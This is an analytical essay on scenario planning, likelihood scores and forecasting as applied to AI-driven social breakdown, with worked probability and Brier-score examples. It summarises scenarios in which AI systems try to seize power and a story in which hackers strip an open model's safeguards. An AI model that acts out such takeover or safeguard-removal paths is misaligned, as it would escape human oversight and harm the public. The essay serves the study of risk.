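# Scenario planning for AI-driven social breakdown, its likelihood scores and escalation stories, and their limits

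## What scenarios, likelihood scores and forecasts each claim

In scenario planning, people write several descriptions of how events might unfold and test their plans against each one. Governments, think tanks, investors and AI researchers have all applied it to artificial intelligence, and some of their scenarios end with mass unemployment, riots, or hospitals and payment systems that stop working. Such endings can be called AI-driven social breakdown, meaning a large-scale loss of public order, trust or basic services, with AI as a main cause. A recession or a single cyberattack on one hospital does not qualify by itself, though either could contribute to such a breakdown.

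Readers often confuse scenarios, likelihood scores and forecasts, which involve claims of different strength. A scenario describes a possible future and the events leading to it, without a claim that it will happen. A likelihood score is a judgement of how likely something is, which planners mostly use to compare dangers. A forecast gives a probability for a defined event by a stated date, so that people can check it.

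### How AI harms could compound

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes how several lesser harms might combine into something much larger, so that breakdown need not come from one spectacular failure. He uses "threat model" to mean a systematic look at one mechanism by which AI might lead to catastrophe. A polycrisis is a cluster of crises that make one another worse.

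His model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, those harms will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the total will be large enough to cause, or amount to, a catastrophe. If D, I and W are the damage that disinformation, inequality and wider access to dangerous weapons would each do in isolation, the second claim is that all three at once do far more damage than D + I + W.

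Some of the interaction is direct: people whom inequality has alienated may believe disinformation more readily. Bales puts more weight on an indirect route, in which one harm leaves society less able to deal with the rest. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. More people compete for elite positions than there are positions, the losers turn against the existing elite with popular support, and the unrest weakens the state.
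- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions. Covid did this in Britain, where at its peaks the health system had little capacity left for anything else.
- Wealth could insulate elites from the damage. A failed public hospital matters less to somebody who can pay for a private one, so the people with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation could leave the public unable to agree on what has gone wrong, let alone on a remedy.

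A terrorist attack with a biological weapon would then do more harm, because society would already have less money, trust and attention left. Bales also describes a loop in which disinformation makes society function worse, unemployment rises, alienation grows, and alienated people become even more open to disinformation. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses systems analysis to reach a similar picture, in which disruptions accumulate and wear down resilience until some trigger causes a collapse.

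Both authors write about existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is a much more severe outcome than social breakdown. Breakdown is a middle step in Bales's causal chain and need not be part of the final outcome. One of the endings he describes is a lasting dictatorship, which might keep public order.

Bales accepts that the interactions could also reduce harm. A dramatic AI accident might prompt regulation that prevents other harms, AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, and governments that use AI well might gain capacity. He sets these possibilities aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA engineers ask how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. That is a reasonable way to build a threat model, but it doesn't yield a probability, and Bales says only that the mechanism is plausible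 enough to deserve more work. Some of his evidence is also dated. In February 2025 he called language models' cyber skills rudimentary, but the UK's Government Office for Science reports in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that AI systems crossed critical thresholds for severe misuse during 2025. This makes one part of the polycrisis more credible, but it does little to support the claim that the harms would interact, which is harder to establish.

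### From a possible future to a checkable claim

The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future. It describes scenarios as alternative images "without ascribed likelihoods". Someone who publishes a scenario therefore claims only that the events fit together and could happen. A critic can object that the events don't fit together, but not that they failed to occur by the date given.

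*AI Scenarios 2030* contains five scenarios of this pure kind. The Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023 from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people adopt it, each with two extreme outcomes. This gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely. The 2026 update keeps the method, adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, and explicitly excludes estimates of likelihood.

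One of the updated scenarios, "Transformation Economy", describes something fairly close to AI-driven social breakdown. From 2029 AI can do most of what a remote worker does, only half of the people it replaces find new jobs, unemployment reaches recession-era levels, and there are large anti-AI protests. The scenario scores 4 out of 5 for labour displacement, on an axis that runs from AI mostly helping workers to AI mostly replacing them. This score is not a likelihood, though readers used to government risk lists could take it for one.

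A likelihood score may be a rating from 1 to 5, a verbal label such as "unlikely", or a percentage. A planner who gives riots a 4 and the collapse of the banking system a 2 judges riots more likely, but not necessarily twice as likely. The ratings indicate roughly how much more likely riots are only if the scale ties each rating to a range of probabilities. Government planners often score a reasonable worst case, which is the severe but plausible version of a risk that they prepare for. The score applies only to that version, so a low score for a week-long national blackout doesn't mean that a blackout lasting an afternoon is unlikely.

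In ordinary speech, a forecast is the outcome someone thinks most likely, and the IPCC uses the word in roughly that way in its online definitions. People who want to grade forecasts need a stricter definition. "Unemployment will probably reach recession levels" is too vague to grade because it has no date or threshold. A gradable version would be "There is a 15% chance that the official UK unemployment rate exceeds 10% in any month before January 2031." Forecasters also agree in advance on resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened, to avoid later disputes about what terms like "recession levels" meant. Social breakdown is hard to forecast this way because loss of trust has no agreed measure, and people can dispute whether AI was a main cause of riots even when the riots clearly happened.

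### Probabilities and how they combine

There is no set of past AI-driven breakdowns to count, so any probability someone gives for one is subjective, meaning that it expresses that person's degree of belief as a number between 0 and 1. For example, someone whose subjective probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3 should be willing to pay up to 30p for a ticket that is worth £1 if it rains. Two well-informed people can give different probabilities for the same event without either having miscalculated.

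A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst puts mass unemployment by 2035 at 0.1. She puts serious unrest at 0.3 if mass unemployment occurs and at 0.02 if it doesn't. Her overall probability of unrest is

(0.3 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.9) = 0.048.

A newspaper that reported her as giving unrest a 30% chance would overstate her estimate about sixfold. It is easy to misread threat models in the same way. Bales assumes, without arguing for it, that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. Any risk estimate drawn from his model would be conditional on all three assumptions. An overall estimate would also require the probability that they all hold and the risk if any of them fails.

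The conjunction rule says that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. In the analyst's case, mass unemployment and unrest together have a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is lower than the 0.1 for unemployment or the 0.048 for unrest. Each further uncertain step in a story lowers its probability. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.33.

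In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that AI scenarios will seem more likely the more detailed and vivid they are, although each added event can only lower a scenario's probability or leave it unchanged. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Experiments have tested how far imagining a scenario shifts people's estimates of its likelihood.

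Sceptics of scenarios sometimes forget that the rule applies to a particular story, not to its outcome. A society might break down through a banking crisis, a disputed election, a run of cyberattacks or some route nobody has written about, and the probability of breakdown covers all of these. So even if one detailed scenario has a probability of 1%, the probability of breakdown could be higher.

### Grading forecasts

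Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, about 10 of them should happen. If 25 happen, her estimates were far too low.

Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. Imagine a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100. A forecaster who gives a 0.2 probability of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A colleague says 0.8 on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them. On the other 80 days she says 0.05, and it rains on 4. Her forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they are more useful because they distinguish the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

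The Brier score captures that difference. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it at a time when, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained, meteorologists had been arguing about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century. For a yes-or-no event the score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average:

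Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, xᵢ is its outcome and n is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and a forecast of 0.2 for the same event scores 0.04. Had the event happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.64. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything always gets 0.25. In the rainy town, the forecaster who repeats 0.2 averages 0.16 and her colleague averages 0.07.

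Squaring the gap is also meant to reward honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. So a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2 expects a score of 0.16 if she says so, 0.20 if she rounds down to zero and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 0.5.

Judging forecasters by their scores takes many resolved questions, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 1. Suppose Anna gives social breakdown by 2030 a probability of 0.05 and Ben gives it 0.2. If no breakdown happens by then, Anna scores 0.0025 and Ben 0.04, where lower is better. But Anna gave that outcome a probability of 0.95 and Ben gave it 0.8, a ratio of about 1.2, which is very weak evidence in her favour. If society does break down, the ratio is 4 to 1 in Ben's favour. That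 is stronger evidence but still far from proof, because events with a probability of 0.05 happen one time in twenty.

Even ten questions provide little evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 20% chance each, and is exactly right, there is still about an 11% chance that none of them happens. A hundred such questions provide much better evidence. If the forecasts are accurate, about 5 events should happen when each was given a 5% chance and about 20 when each was given 20%, and the two records will rarely look alike by luck. The questions must be reasonably independent, though. Ten forecasts about unemployment, bank failures and riots that all depend on the same crisis are closer to one test than to ten.

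Forecasting tournaments produce large numbers of forecasts by asking many people many questions that resolve within months or a few years. Superforecasters are people selected for unusually accurate results in past tournaments. Their record is evidence about their judgement in general, but tournament scores alone cannot show whether that skill carries over to rare events decades away.

### Why planners tell stories

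Scenario writers often use one of two structures, neither of which comes with probabilities. A dramatic arc is a story of rising trouble, a climax and a resolution. For example, layoffs spread, a bank fails, crowds fill the capital, and a new government restores order. An escalation ladder, which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made famous, is an ordered list of steps by which a conflict or crisis may grow more severe. A ladder for AI unrest might run from petitions to strikes, then to sabotage of data centres, then to armed clashes. People can stop at any step on a ladder or go back down, but writers using a dramatic arc feel more pressure to reach the climax because readers expect one.

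Planners use stories mainly because a story makes an unfamiliar event concrete enough to plan for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) gives an example from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme required insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The official text specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods downwind. Insurers need details like the street corner and wind direction to look up which buildings and workers they cover, and they can't price "a dirty bomb somewhere in America" without them.

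Risk analysts also can't assign probabilities to events that nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and colleagues consider this the main obstacle in assessing advanced AI. Once someone describes an event in a scenario, people can at least start to argue about how likely it is.

National security planners had used scenarios for decades before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attacks gave them a new reason to. Montgomery and Nelson recount that US agencies had received warnings about aircraft as weapons but did not act on them because they found such a plot highly unlikely, in effect treating a small probability as zero. "Possibilistic" thinking guards against this mistake by having planners set likelihood aside for a while and consider what the event would do. Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, had already produced findings that were useful whether or not such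 an attack ever happened. It revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, that state and federal authorities would clash, and that policymakers had few responses available.

Stories also help hold an audience's attention. The UK government's *effectively creating and communicating futures outputs* (2022) recommends using narrative to engage policymakers. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends using scenarios to help people move from theoretical to more realistic assessments of a policy's effects.

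Montgomery and Nelson point out that vivid, frightening scenarios lead people to treat a possible event as probable, and that a few exotic stories can distract from more ordinary and more likely dangers. They cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher on the nuclear war scenarios produced in 1960 by the American research organisation RAND. Ninety per cent of them assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a highly unlikely way for a war to begin. Planning for surprise encouraged commanders to keep missiles on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental launch more likely.

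## How the Centre for Future Generations built five AI scenarios

The RAND planners who assumed a surprise attack in 90% of their war scenarios may have written each one well, but the problem was their choice of which wars to describe. Readers can rarely check such choices, because authors publish the finished scenarios and not the ones they rejected. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is an exception. Its staff developed the five scenarios in *The future of AI* between August 2024 and April 2025, mainly for policymakers, and the Centre also published a detailed account of how they did it.

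### From 25 parameters to 512 combinations

The staff used morphological analysis, in which planners list every possible combination of the factors' values and discard those that make no sense, as the Government Office for Science did with its 32 combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly with more factors and values. Three factors with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and five factors with three values each give 243.

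After reading earlier scenario projects and talking to specialists, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, which it calls parameters. Each could plausibly change a major decision about policy, investment or research. The staff then cut the list to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They set aside "upstream" parameters, which matter mainly because they influence something else on the list, and "downstream" ones, which are mainly results. Each of the nine survivors is a statement that is either true or false in a given future:

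- AI agents reliably carry out well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs.
- AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster.
- Safeguards on closed models (those whose developers keep them private) and on biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse. The Centre counts misuse as large-scale if it causes over a million deaths, does over $100 billion of damage or changes an election outcome by more than 3%.
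- Developers know how to make AI systems share their goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work. The Centre calls this scalable alignment.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download a very powerful model, defined as one whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Such models are called open-weight.
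- The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other in AI.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

Nine true-or-false statements give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Keeping all 25 parameters would have given more than 33 million.

Several of the statements, such as the one with the 10²⁷ threshold, would become forecasts with little more than a date and a probability added. The Centre supplied neither because it needed the statements only to distinguish the scenarios from one another.

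The cut from 25 to nine removed most of the factors that someone studying social breakdown would want to vary. The Centre defined job loss as AI adding at least five percentage points to US unemployment, and classed it as downstream because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. It classed public backlash and a global economic crisis as upstream. As a result, the staff never systematically compared futures with the same technology but different amounts of unemployment or public anger. Those differences could be large, since a country with generous unemployment benefits might stay calm through layoffs that cause riots elsewhere. In 2026, by contrast, the Government Office for Science added labour displacement to the uncertainties behind its own AI scenarios.

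### Cutting 512 combinations to ten stories

The staff discarded combinations that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They looked at pairs and triplets of parameters rather than reading through all 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of values removes 128 combinations at once, and ruling out one triplet removes 64. The Centre describes four such exclusions, made for very different reasons.

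- Without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of everyone while the American lead over China is under a year. This is close to a contradiction, at least if the developer in front is American.
- The US and China will not start an all-out AI race unless AI can automate AI research. This is a claim about how governments behave, and a critic could dispute it. A government might join a race because it expects automated research to arrive soon.
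- Futures with neither automated research nor scalable alignment are less relevant, because the alignment of less capable systems matters less.
- Futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse are also less relevant. The Centre accepts that they could happen, but considers misuse more useful for policymakers to think about and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

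Removing every combination that matches one of these descriptions leaves 210 of the 512. The Centre may have applied other exclusions that it doesn't list, but most of the remaining reduction came from judgement about which futures were alike. The staff grouped combinations into broad stories, such as a US-China conflict, and asked whether changing one more parameter would alter the decisions a policymaker faced. If it wouldn't, they merged the variants. They ended up with about ten stories, the number they had expected because they thought more would overwhelm readers. They didn't vote at this stage, and they didn't use cross-impact analysis, in which planners formally score how strongly each factor affects the others.

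Excluding scenarios where open-weight models prove harmless has the largest effect on what readers see. The Centre left these scenarios out for reasons unrelated to their likelihood, but someone who reads the set could reasonably conclude that powerful models are usually misused once they become freely available.

### Drafting and expert comments

The staff then wrote each story year by year. Stories that began alike had the same text until an event separated them. Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the stories. The Centre did not invite people who worked directly for AI companies. It borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts give their views over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what others think.

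The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November, after the staff had chosen the parameters and the main stories. The staff had assumed that a state-backed AI race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so the Centre wrote both endings. The group was better placed to improve some parts of the scenarios than others. The Centre mentions expertise in AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, American national security and biological risks, but does not mention unemployment or civil unrest.

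The Centre also drew graphs of how much computing power the largest training runs would use in each scenario. The initial growth rates range from 2.5 times a year in the slowest scenario to 3.5 times in the fastest. The staff picked these rates to match the stories, so the graphs illustrate the scenarios but are not independent evidence for them.

### Where society breaks down in the five futures

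The ten stories became five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: progress slows, and cheap, specialised AI spreads | A Bright Winter: investors lose money, but society adapts | Decentralised Mayhem: criminals use open-weight agents for mass hacking |
| Big AI: a few firms dominate the market for capable agents | The Agent Economy: growth continues, but workers may lose out | Silicon Blackmail: firms become too powerful for governments to challenge |
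| Diplomacy: a major AI incident, the "Nova Breach", slows development | Licensed Utopia: progress continues under control | Unstable Pause: competition restarts the race |
| Arms Race: states back rival AI projects | Hot War: China invades Taiwan, which disrupts supply chains | Multipolar World: rivalry continues without open war |
| Take-off: AI fully automates AI research | The Cognitive Revolution: superintelligence without the loss of control | Loss of Control: AI systems try to consolidate power in 2031 and 2032 |

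Decentralised Mayhem comes closest to AI-driven social breakdown. An American company releases an open-weight agent in late 2027 with safeguards meant to survive tampering. In December a research collective removes them without degrading the model. Hackers then attack so many targets that poorly protected systems fail, and ransomware hits shops, logistics networks and local governments. Disinformation spreads at the same time, people stop trusting digital news, and protests break out in major capitals. The American authorities shut down thousands of infected servers, which causes billions of dollars of further damage. Governments then ban the open release of large models, NATO and the EU build up their cyber defences, and by mid-2029 constant vigilance has become a normal part of life.

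The story meets the definition more because people lose trust and basic services than because public order fails. It also follows a dramatic arc. Of the five scenarios, the one with the slowest AI progress has the clearest breakdown. The hackers' agents are not especially clever, but there are a great many of them and nobody can call them back. A planner who prepares for breakdown only if AI becomes superhuman would miss this risk.

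The other candidates fit less well. Hot War could produce shortages and disorder, but the invasion would be the immediate cause and AI rivalry an indirect one. In Silicon Blackmail and Loss of Control, the central problem is who holds power, and order could survive under the new rulers. Mass unemployment is not the main cause of breakdown in any of the ten endings, which is unsurprising because the Centre left job loss out of its nine parameters.

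In Plateau's main storyline, progress levels off and funding for large AI projects dries up by late 2026. Neither had happened by October of that year. This doesn't refute the scenario, but it should make planners take the possibility of slow progress less seriously. How much less is hard to say, because the Centre decided not to attach likelihoods to its scenarios, so there is no earlier number to revise.

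### Shell, Wack and the two-by-two grid

The practice of leaving out likelihoods owes a lot to Pierre Wack, a French planner who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s. His 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, describes how his team began by separating what was bound to happen from what was still uncertain. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, people downstream can count on a flood within days. Similarly, the team argued before the 1973 oil crisis that some producing countries would soon have little reason to keep raising output because they could not usefully spend the extra money.

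Shell's managers expected oil to stay cheap. Wack's team listed three things this would require: large new discoveries, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no serious interruption to supply despite very little spare capacity. The team called this the "three-miracle" future. When Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973 and prices rose roughly fourfold, Shell's managers had at least thought about such a shock.

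Wack's team persuaded managers that their favourite future was improbable by listing three miracles that would all have to happen together. This is an argument from the conjunction rule, and the team made it without giving any numbers.

Later consultants simplified the method. Peter Schwartz, who followed Wack at Shell, popularised one such version through his firm, Global Business Network. Planners choose the two uncertainties that matter most and draw them as crossing axes, and each of the four quadrants becomes a world. They can do this in a workshop of a day or two, and the result is easy to remember, but every other uncertainty has to stay fixed or become a detail inside one of the worlds.

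The Centre chose morphological analysis partly to get beyond two axes, but it introduces its finished scenarios using only two: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. These axes allow only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. They also leave out misuse, alignment and treaties, which the Centre had included in its analysis.

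### The dispute over leaving out probabilities

Wack objected that forecasts tend to work while the world stays much the same and fail when it changes, which is when a company most needs them. He wanted managers to understand the forces behind events so that they could recognise a change early, instead of waiting for an expert's forecast. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Schwartz added a practical worry that once scenarios carry probabilities, people seriously consider only the most probable one. If Shell's managers had been told that cheap oil was 70% likely, many would have ignored the other scenarios.

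One objection to publishing scenarios without probabilities is that readers will supply their own. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider raised this objection in *Nature* in 2001, after the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without ranking them. Officials deciding how much to spend on flood defences must give the scenarios some weight, and Schneider thought experts would guess better than officials. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that emissions depend on human choices and that no repeated experiment can show how often each scenario would occur. They feared that expert guesses would give a false impression of knowledge.

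The point about choices is the stronger part of this reply. It would be odd to tell a diplomat that an AI treaty has a 10% chance when the treaty depends partly on what she does next. The Centre gives a similar reason, that it wants policymakers to look at the decisions leading to each future. But probabilities can still be useful, because most readers control very little of what happens. A mayor deciding whether to pay for backup computer systems has almost no influence over the treaty, so an estimate of its chances could help him plan.

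Practitioners also say that planners don't need probabilities if a policy works in every scenario. That is true, but such a policy may not exist. Suppose a reserve of emergency IT staff costs £1 billion, would save £20 billion in a future like Decentralised Mayhem, and is useless otherwise. It is worth the money only if the probability of such a future is above 5%. A minister who approves or rejects the reserve implicitly judges whether the probability is above that threshold.

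The Centre's own work also suggests that likelihood is hard to keep out of scenario planning. Its staff dropped the scenario of a US-China race without automated research because they thought it unlikely. One of its key takeaways, that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", is a likelihood judgement about the whole set. The scenarios cannot support that judgement because their selection favoured trouble that was relevant to decisions. Leaving the numbers off the finished scenarios mostly makes such judgements harder to see and challenge.

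Details that explain how one event leads to the next make a story more plausible, but under the conjunction rule they can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged. It is therefore also a mistake to read "plausible" as a weaker form of "probable". Decentralised Mayhem needs a successful training run, leaked research secrets, an open release, a broken safeguard and officials who ignore warnings. A reader can find each of these steps convincing and still doubt that they will all happen. Even without those details, if the 210 remaining combinations were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.5%.

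The most dramatic scenario is not necessarily the least likely. The Centre estimated how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. Its estimate for the end of 2025 in Take-off, the fastest scenario, was 1.21, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The match covers only one test in the scenario's first year, so it does not make superintelligence the expected outcome. But a reader who assumed the slower scenarios were the sensible middle of the range would have disagreed with the median forecast from the start.

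### Which catastrophes people write about

One organisation's selection of scenarios can mislead, and a large collection from many authors may be more representative. We can test this with the AIxrisks review of 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* ("95 scenarios of AI catastrophe"), the review's researchers screened 3,184 documents and kept 58 works that described at least one complete path to human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. They found 95 scenarios and sorted them into eight categories.

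Four of the categories concern AI gaining control of the future: a single system, several independent systems or a coordinated group of systems seizes power, or humans gradually hand it over. Two concern power held by people, through AI-backed totalitarian rule or inequality after workers lose their place in the labour market. The last two are dangerous inventions and automated war. Half of the categories are therefore about AI taking over, and only one starts from job loss. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the unstated assumptions behind writing on AI and existential risk, and likewise describe a literature centred on power-seeking machines that seize control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole.

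The AIxrisks review warns that the number of scenarios in a category does not show how likely that category is, because authors write about what interests them and reviewers choose where to look. Crime novels, for example, contain far more murders than accidental falls, although falls kill far more people. Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute's *Solving the Right Problem* appears to be the project page for the same review, since an MIT FutureTech researcher co-wrote the review. The partners took their first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing how to keep advanced AI under control. They excluded work on harms such as misinformation unless it connected them to an existential outcome. That rule would exclude Decentralised Mayhem, because society recovers in that scenario. The review therefore covers permanent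 catastrophe well but offers much less on temporary breakdown.

The Centre for Future Generations drew on a 2021 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, invited him and his colleague Eli Lifland to comment on its drafts, and took upper limits for computing power from their later scenario, *AI 2027*. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) then included both *AI 2027* and the Centre's scenarios in its search of 130 works for concrete accounts of humans losing control of AI. Treating the two as separate warnings would count some of the same people's assumptions twice.

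## Likelihood and impact scores in Canadian and British risk lists

Pierre Wack's team and the Centre for Future Generations could leave likelihoods off their scenarios. Officials with a fixed emergency budget would find that harder, because they must decide which dangers to prepare for first. Many governments therefore keep a list of dangers, each scored for its likelihood and the harm it would do. Canada and Britain have both published lists that cover AI, but the same score can mean very different things on each.

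### Canada's survey of 35 disruptions

Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) ranks events and conditions that could upset Canadian society. Policy Horizons is the federal government's centre for foresight, the study of possible futures to aid planning. Its staff identified 35 disruptions from published research, interviews and workshops, then surveyed about 500 people inside and outside the government.

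Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of each disruption from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They also chose when each could occur, on a scale from one year to ten or more. For each of seven disruptions that the staff had picked in advance, respondents named two others that would become more likely if it happened.

Policy Horizons averaged the ratings and ranked the disruptions by likelihood and impact combined, but it does not explain how it combined them. The method can change the order. For example, adding the averages would rank a disruption with 4.6 for likelihood and 2.6 for impact above one with 3.5 for both (7.2 against 7.0), while multiplying them would rank it below (about 12.0 against 12.3).

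Four of the disruptions bear closely on AI-driven social breakdown:

| Disruption | Combined rank | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Expected in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 years |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 years |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | Below 10 | 6 years |
| Democratic systems break down | 10 | Below 10 | 9 | 6 years |

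The magazine Canadian Government Executive (2025) pointed out that only four disruptions appear in the top ten for both likelihood and impact: the first two in the table, ecosystem collapse, and overwhelmed emergency services. The other disruptions rated most likely are largely trends that Canadians could already see in 2024, such as unaffordable housing and worsening mental health. The others rated highest for impact mostly involve collapse or war. Respondents ranked a world war first for impact and an American civil war fourth, but neither reached the top ten for likelihood or for the combined score.

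The staff thought the survey underrated some dangers, so they put both wars on a separate list of eight "underanticipated" disruptions. They reasoned that people sometimes judge a severe event improbable because they find it too hard to imagine. That may be true, but the staff replaced the respondents' judgement with their own where the two differed.

### What an average rating can mean

The averages do show officials what their colleagues are most worried about. If 500 people rate two disruptions and one scores well above the other, the gap is unlikely to be chance. Policy Horizons wanted the results to start conversations about policy, and it says in a disclaimer that the futures it describes are plausible but not forecasts.

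Converting the average scores into probabilities would be a mistake, because people can use the scale differently. Of two people who both think an event has a 30% chance, one might call that high and choose 4 while the other chooses 2. The averages also hide disagreement. An average of 3 could come from 500 people who all chose 3, or from 250 who chose 1 and 250 who chose 5.

Respondents may also have rated different events. The title "Artificial intelligence runs wild" suggests machines out of control, but the description beneath it is much milder: AI develops rapidly, its use becomes pervasive, society cannot keep up, and people do not widely understand where it is in use. Some respondents could have pictured unlabelled chatbots and others a national power failure. This may be why the disruption was not on the highest-impact list. By 2026, Canadians could reasonably disagree about whether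 it had already happened.

"Democratic systems break down" is a little easier to pin down because its description includes authoritarian regimes vastly outnumbering democracies. A forecaster would still have to specify who counts the regimes and how large a majority "vastly" means. She might write, "There is a 10% chance that V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, will classify fewer than 60 countries as democracies in its report on the year 2030."

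The survey also separated likelihood from timing. A rating of 4 with an expected date six years away could mean that the event will probably happen by 2030, or that it will probably happen eventually, with 2030 as a middling guess. The average dates are also hard to interpret because averages rarely land at the ends of a scale. Policy Horizons reports that respondents expected none of the disruptions within two years and none ten or more years away, but an average of "ten or more" would require nearly everyone to choose the last option.

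### How one event changes the chance of another

The survey's question about links is a simplified version of cross-impact analysis. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the method in 1966 for a forecasting game that Kaiser Aluminum commissioned. Planners list events, estimate the probability of each, and then estimate how much each event would raise or lower the probability of the others.

In a common version, a computer then simulates the future many times. It picks an event at random and uses the event's probability to decide whether it happens. It then adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events, picks another, and continues until it has decided them all. After thousands of runs, the planners can see how often each event happened and which ones tended to happen together.

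The estimates must be consistent with one another, but often aren't when people make them separately. Let A be "people cannot tell what is true and what is not" and B be "values-based clashes divide society", another of the Canadian disruptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst gives A a probability of 0.3, and B a probability of 0.8 if A happens. The probability that both happen is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. B's overall probability must be at least 0.24, because B happens whenever both do. If the analyst earlier gave B a probability of 0.15, at least one of the three estimates is wrong.

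There is also an upper limit. A fails to happen with a probability of 0.7, and even if B always followed in that case, its probability would be only 0.24 + 0.7 = 0.94. To get an exact figure, the analyst has to estimate how likely B is without A. If she chooses 0.1, then

P(B) = (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.31.

The Canadian survey lacked the data for this check. Respondents gave no probabilities, did not say how strong a link was, and had no way to say that one disruption would make another less likely. But a full analysis of the 35 disruptions would have required estimates for 35 × 34 = 1,190 ordered pairs, and even those would miss cases where two disruptions together trigger a third.

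Policy Horizons nevertheless picked out six closely connected disruptions, including all four in the table above, and argued that the connections made each of them even more likely. That follows only if respondents ignored the connections when they first rated likelihood. In the worked example, the 0.31 for B already includes the cases in which A causes B. An analyst who raised it because A and B are connected would count those cases twice.

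The connection does raise the chance that A and B happen together. If they were independent, that chance would be 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.09, instead of 0.24. This matters for social breakdown because institutions that could handle two crises one after the other may fail when both happen at once, as in Bales's polycrisis model.

The strength of the links between events matters even more when there are more events. Policy Horizons suggests that its six disruptions could form a "perfect storm". If each had a probability of 0.3 and they were independent, the probability of all six happening would be about 0.0007. If they only ever happened together, it would be 0.3, about 400 times higher. A survey that records only which disruptions people connect cannot narrow that range.

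Policy Horizons cautions that the links do not imply cause and effect. Canadian Government Executive nevertheless wrote that if people cannot tell what is true, this "can lead to" clashes over values and the unravelling of national unity.

### The bands behind the British scores

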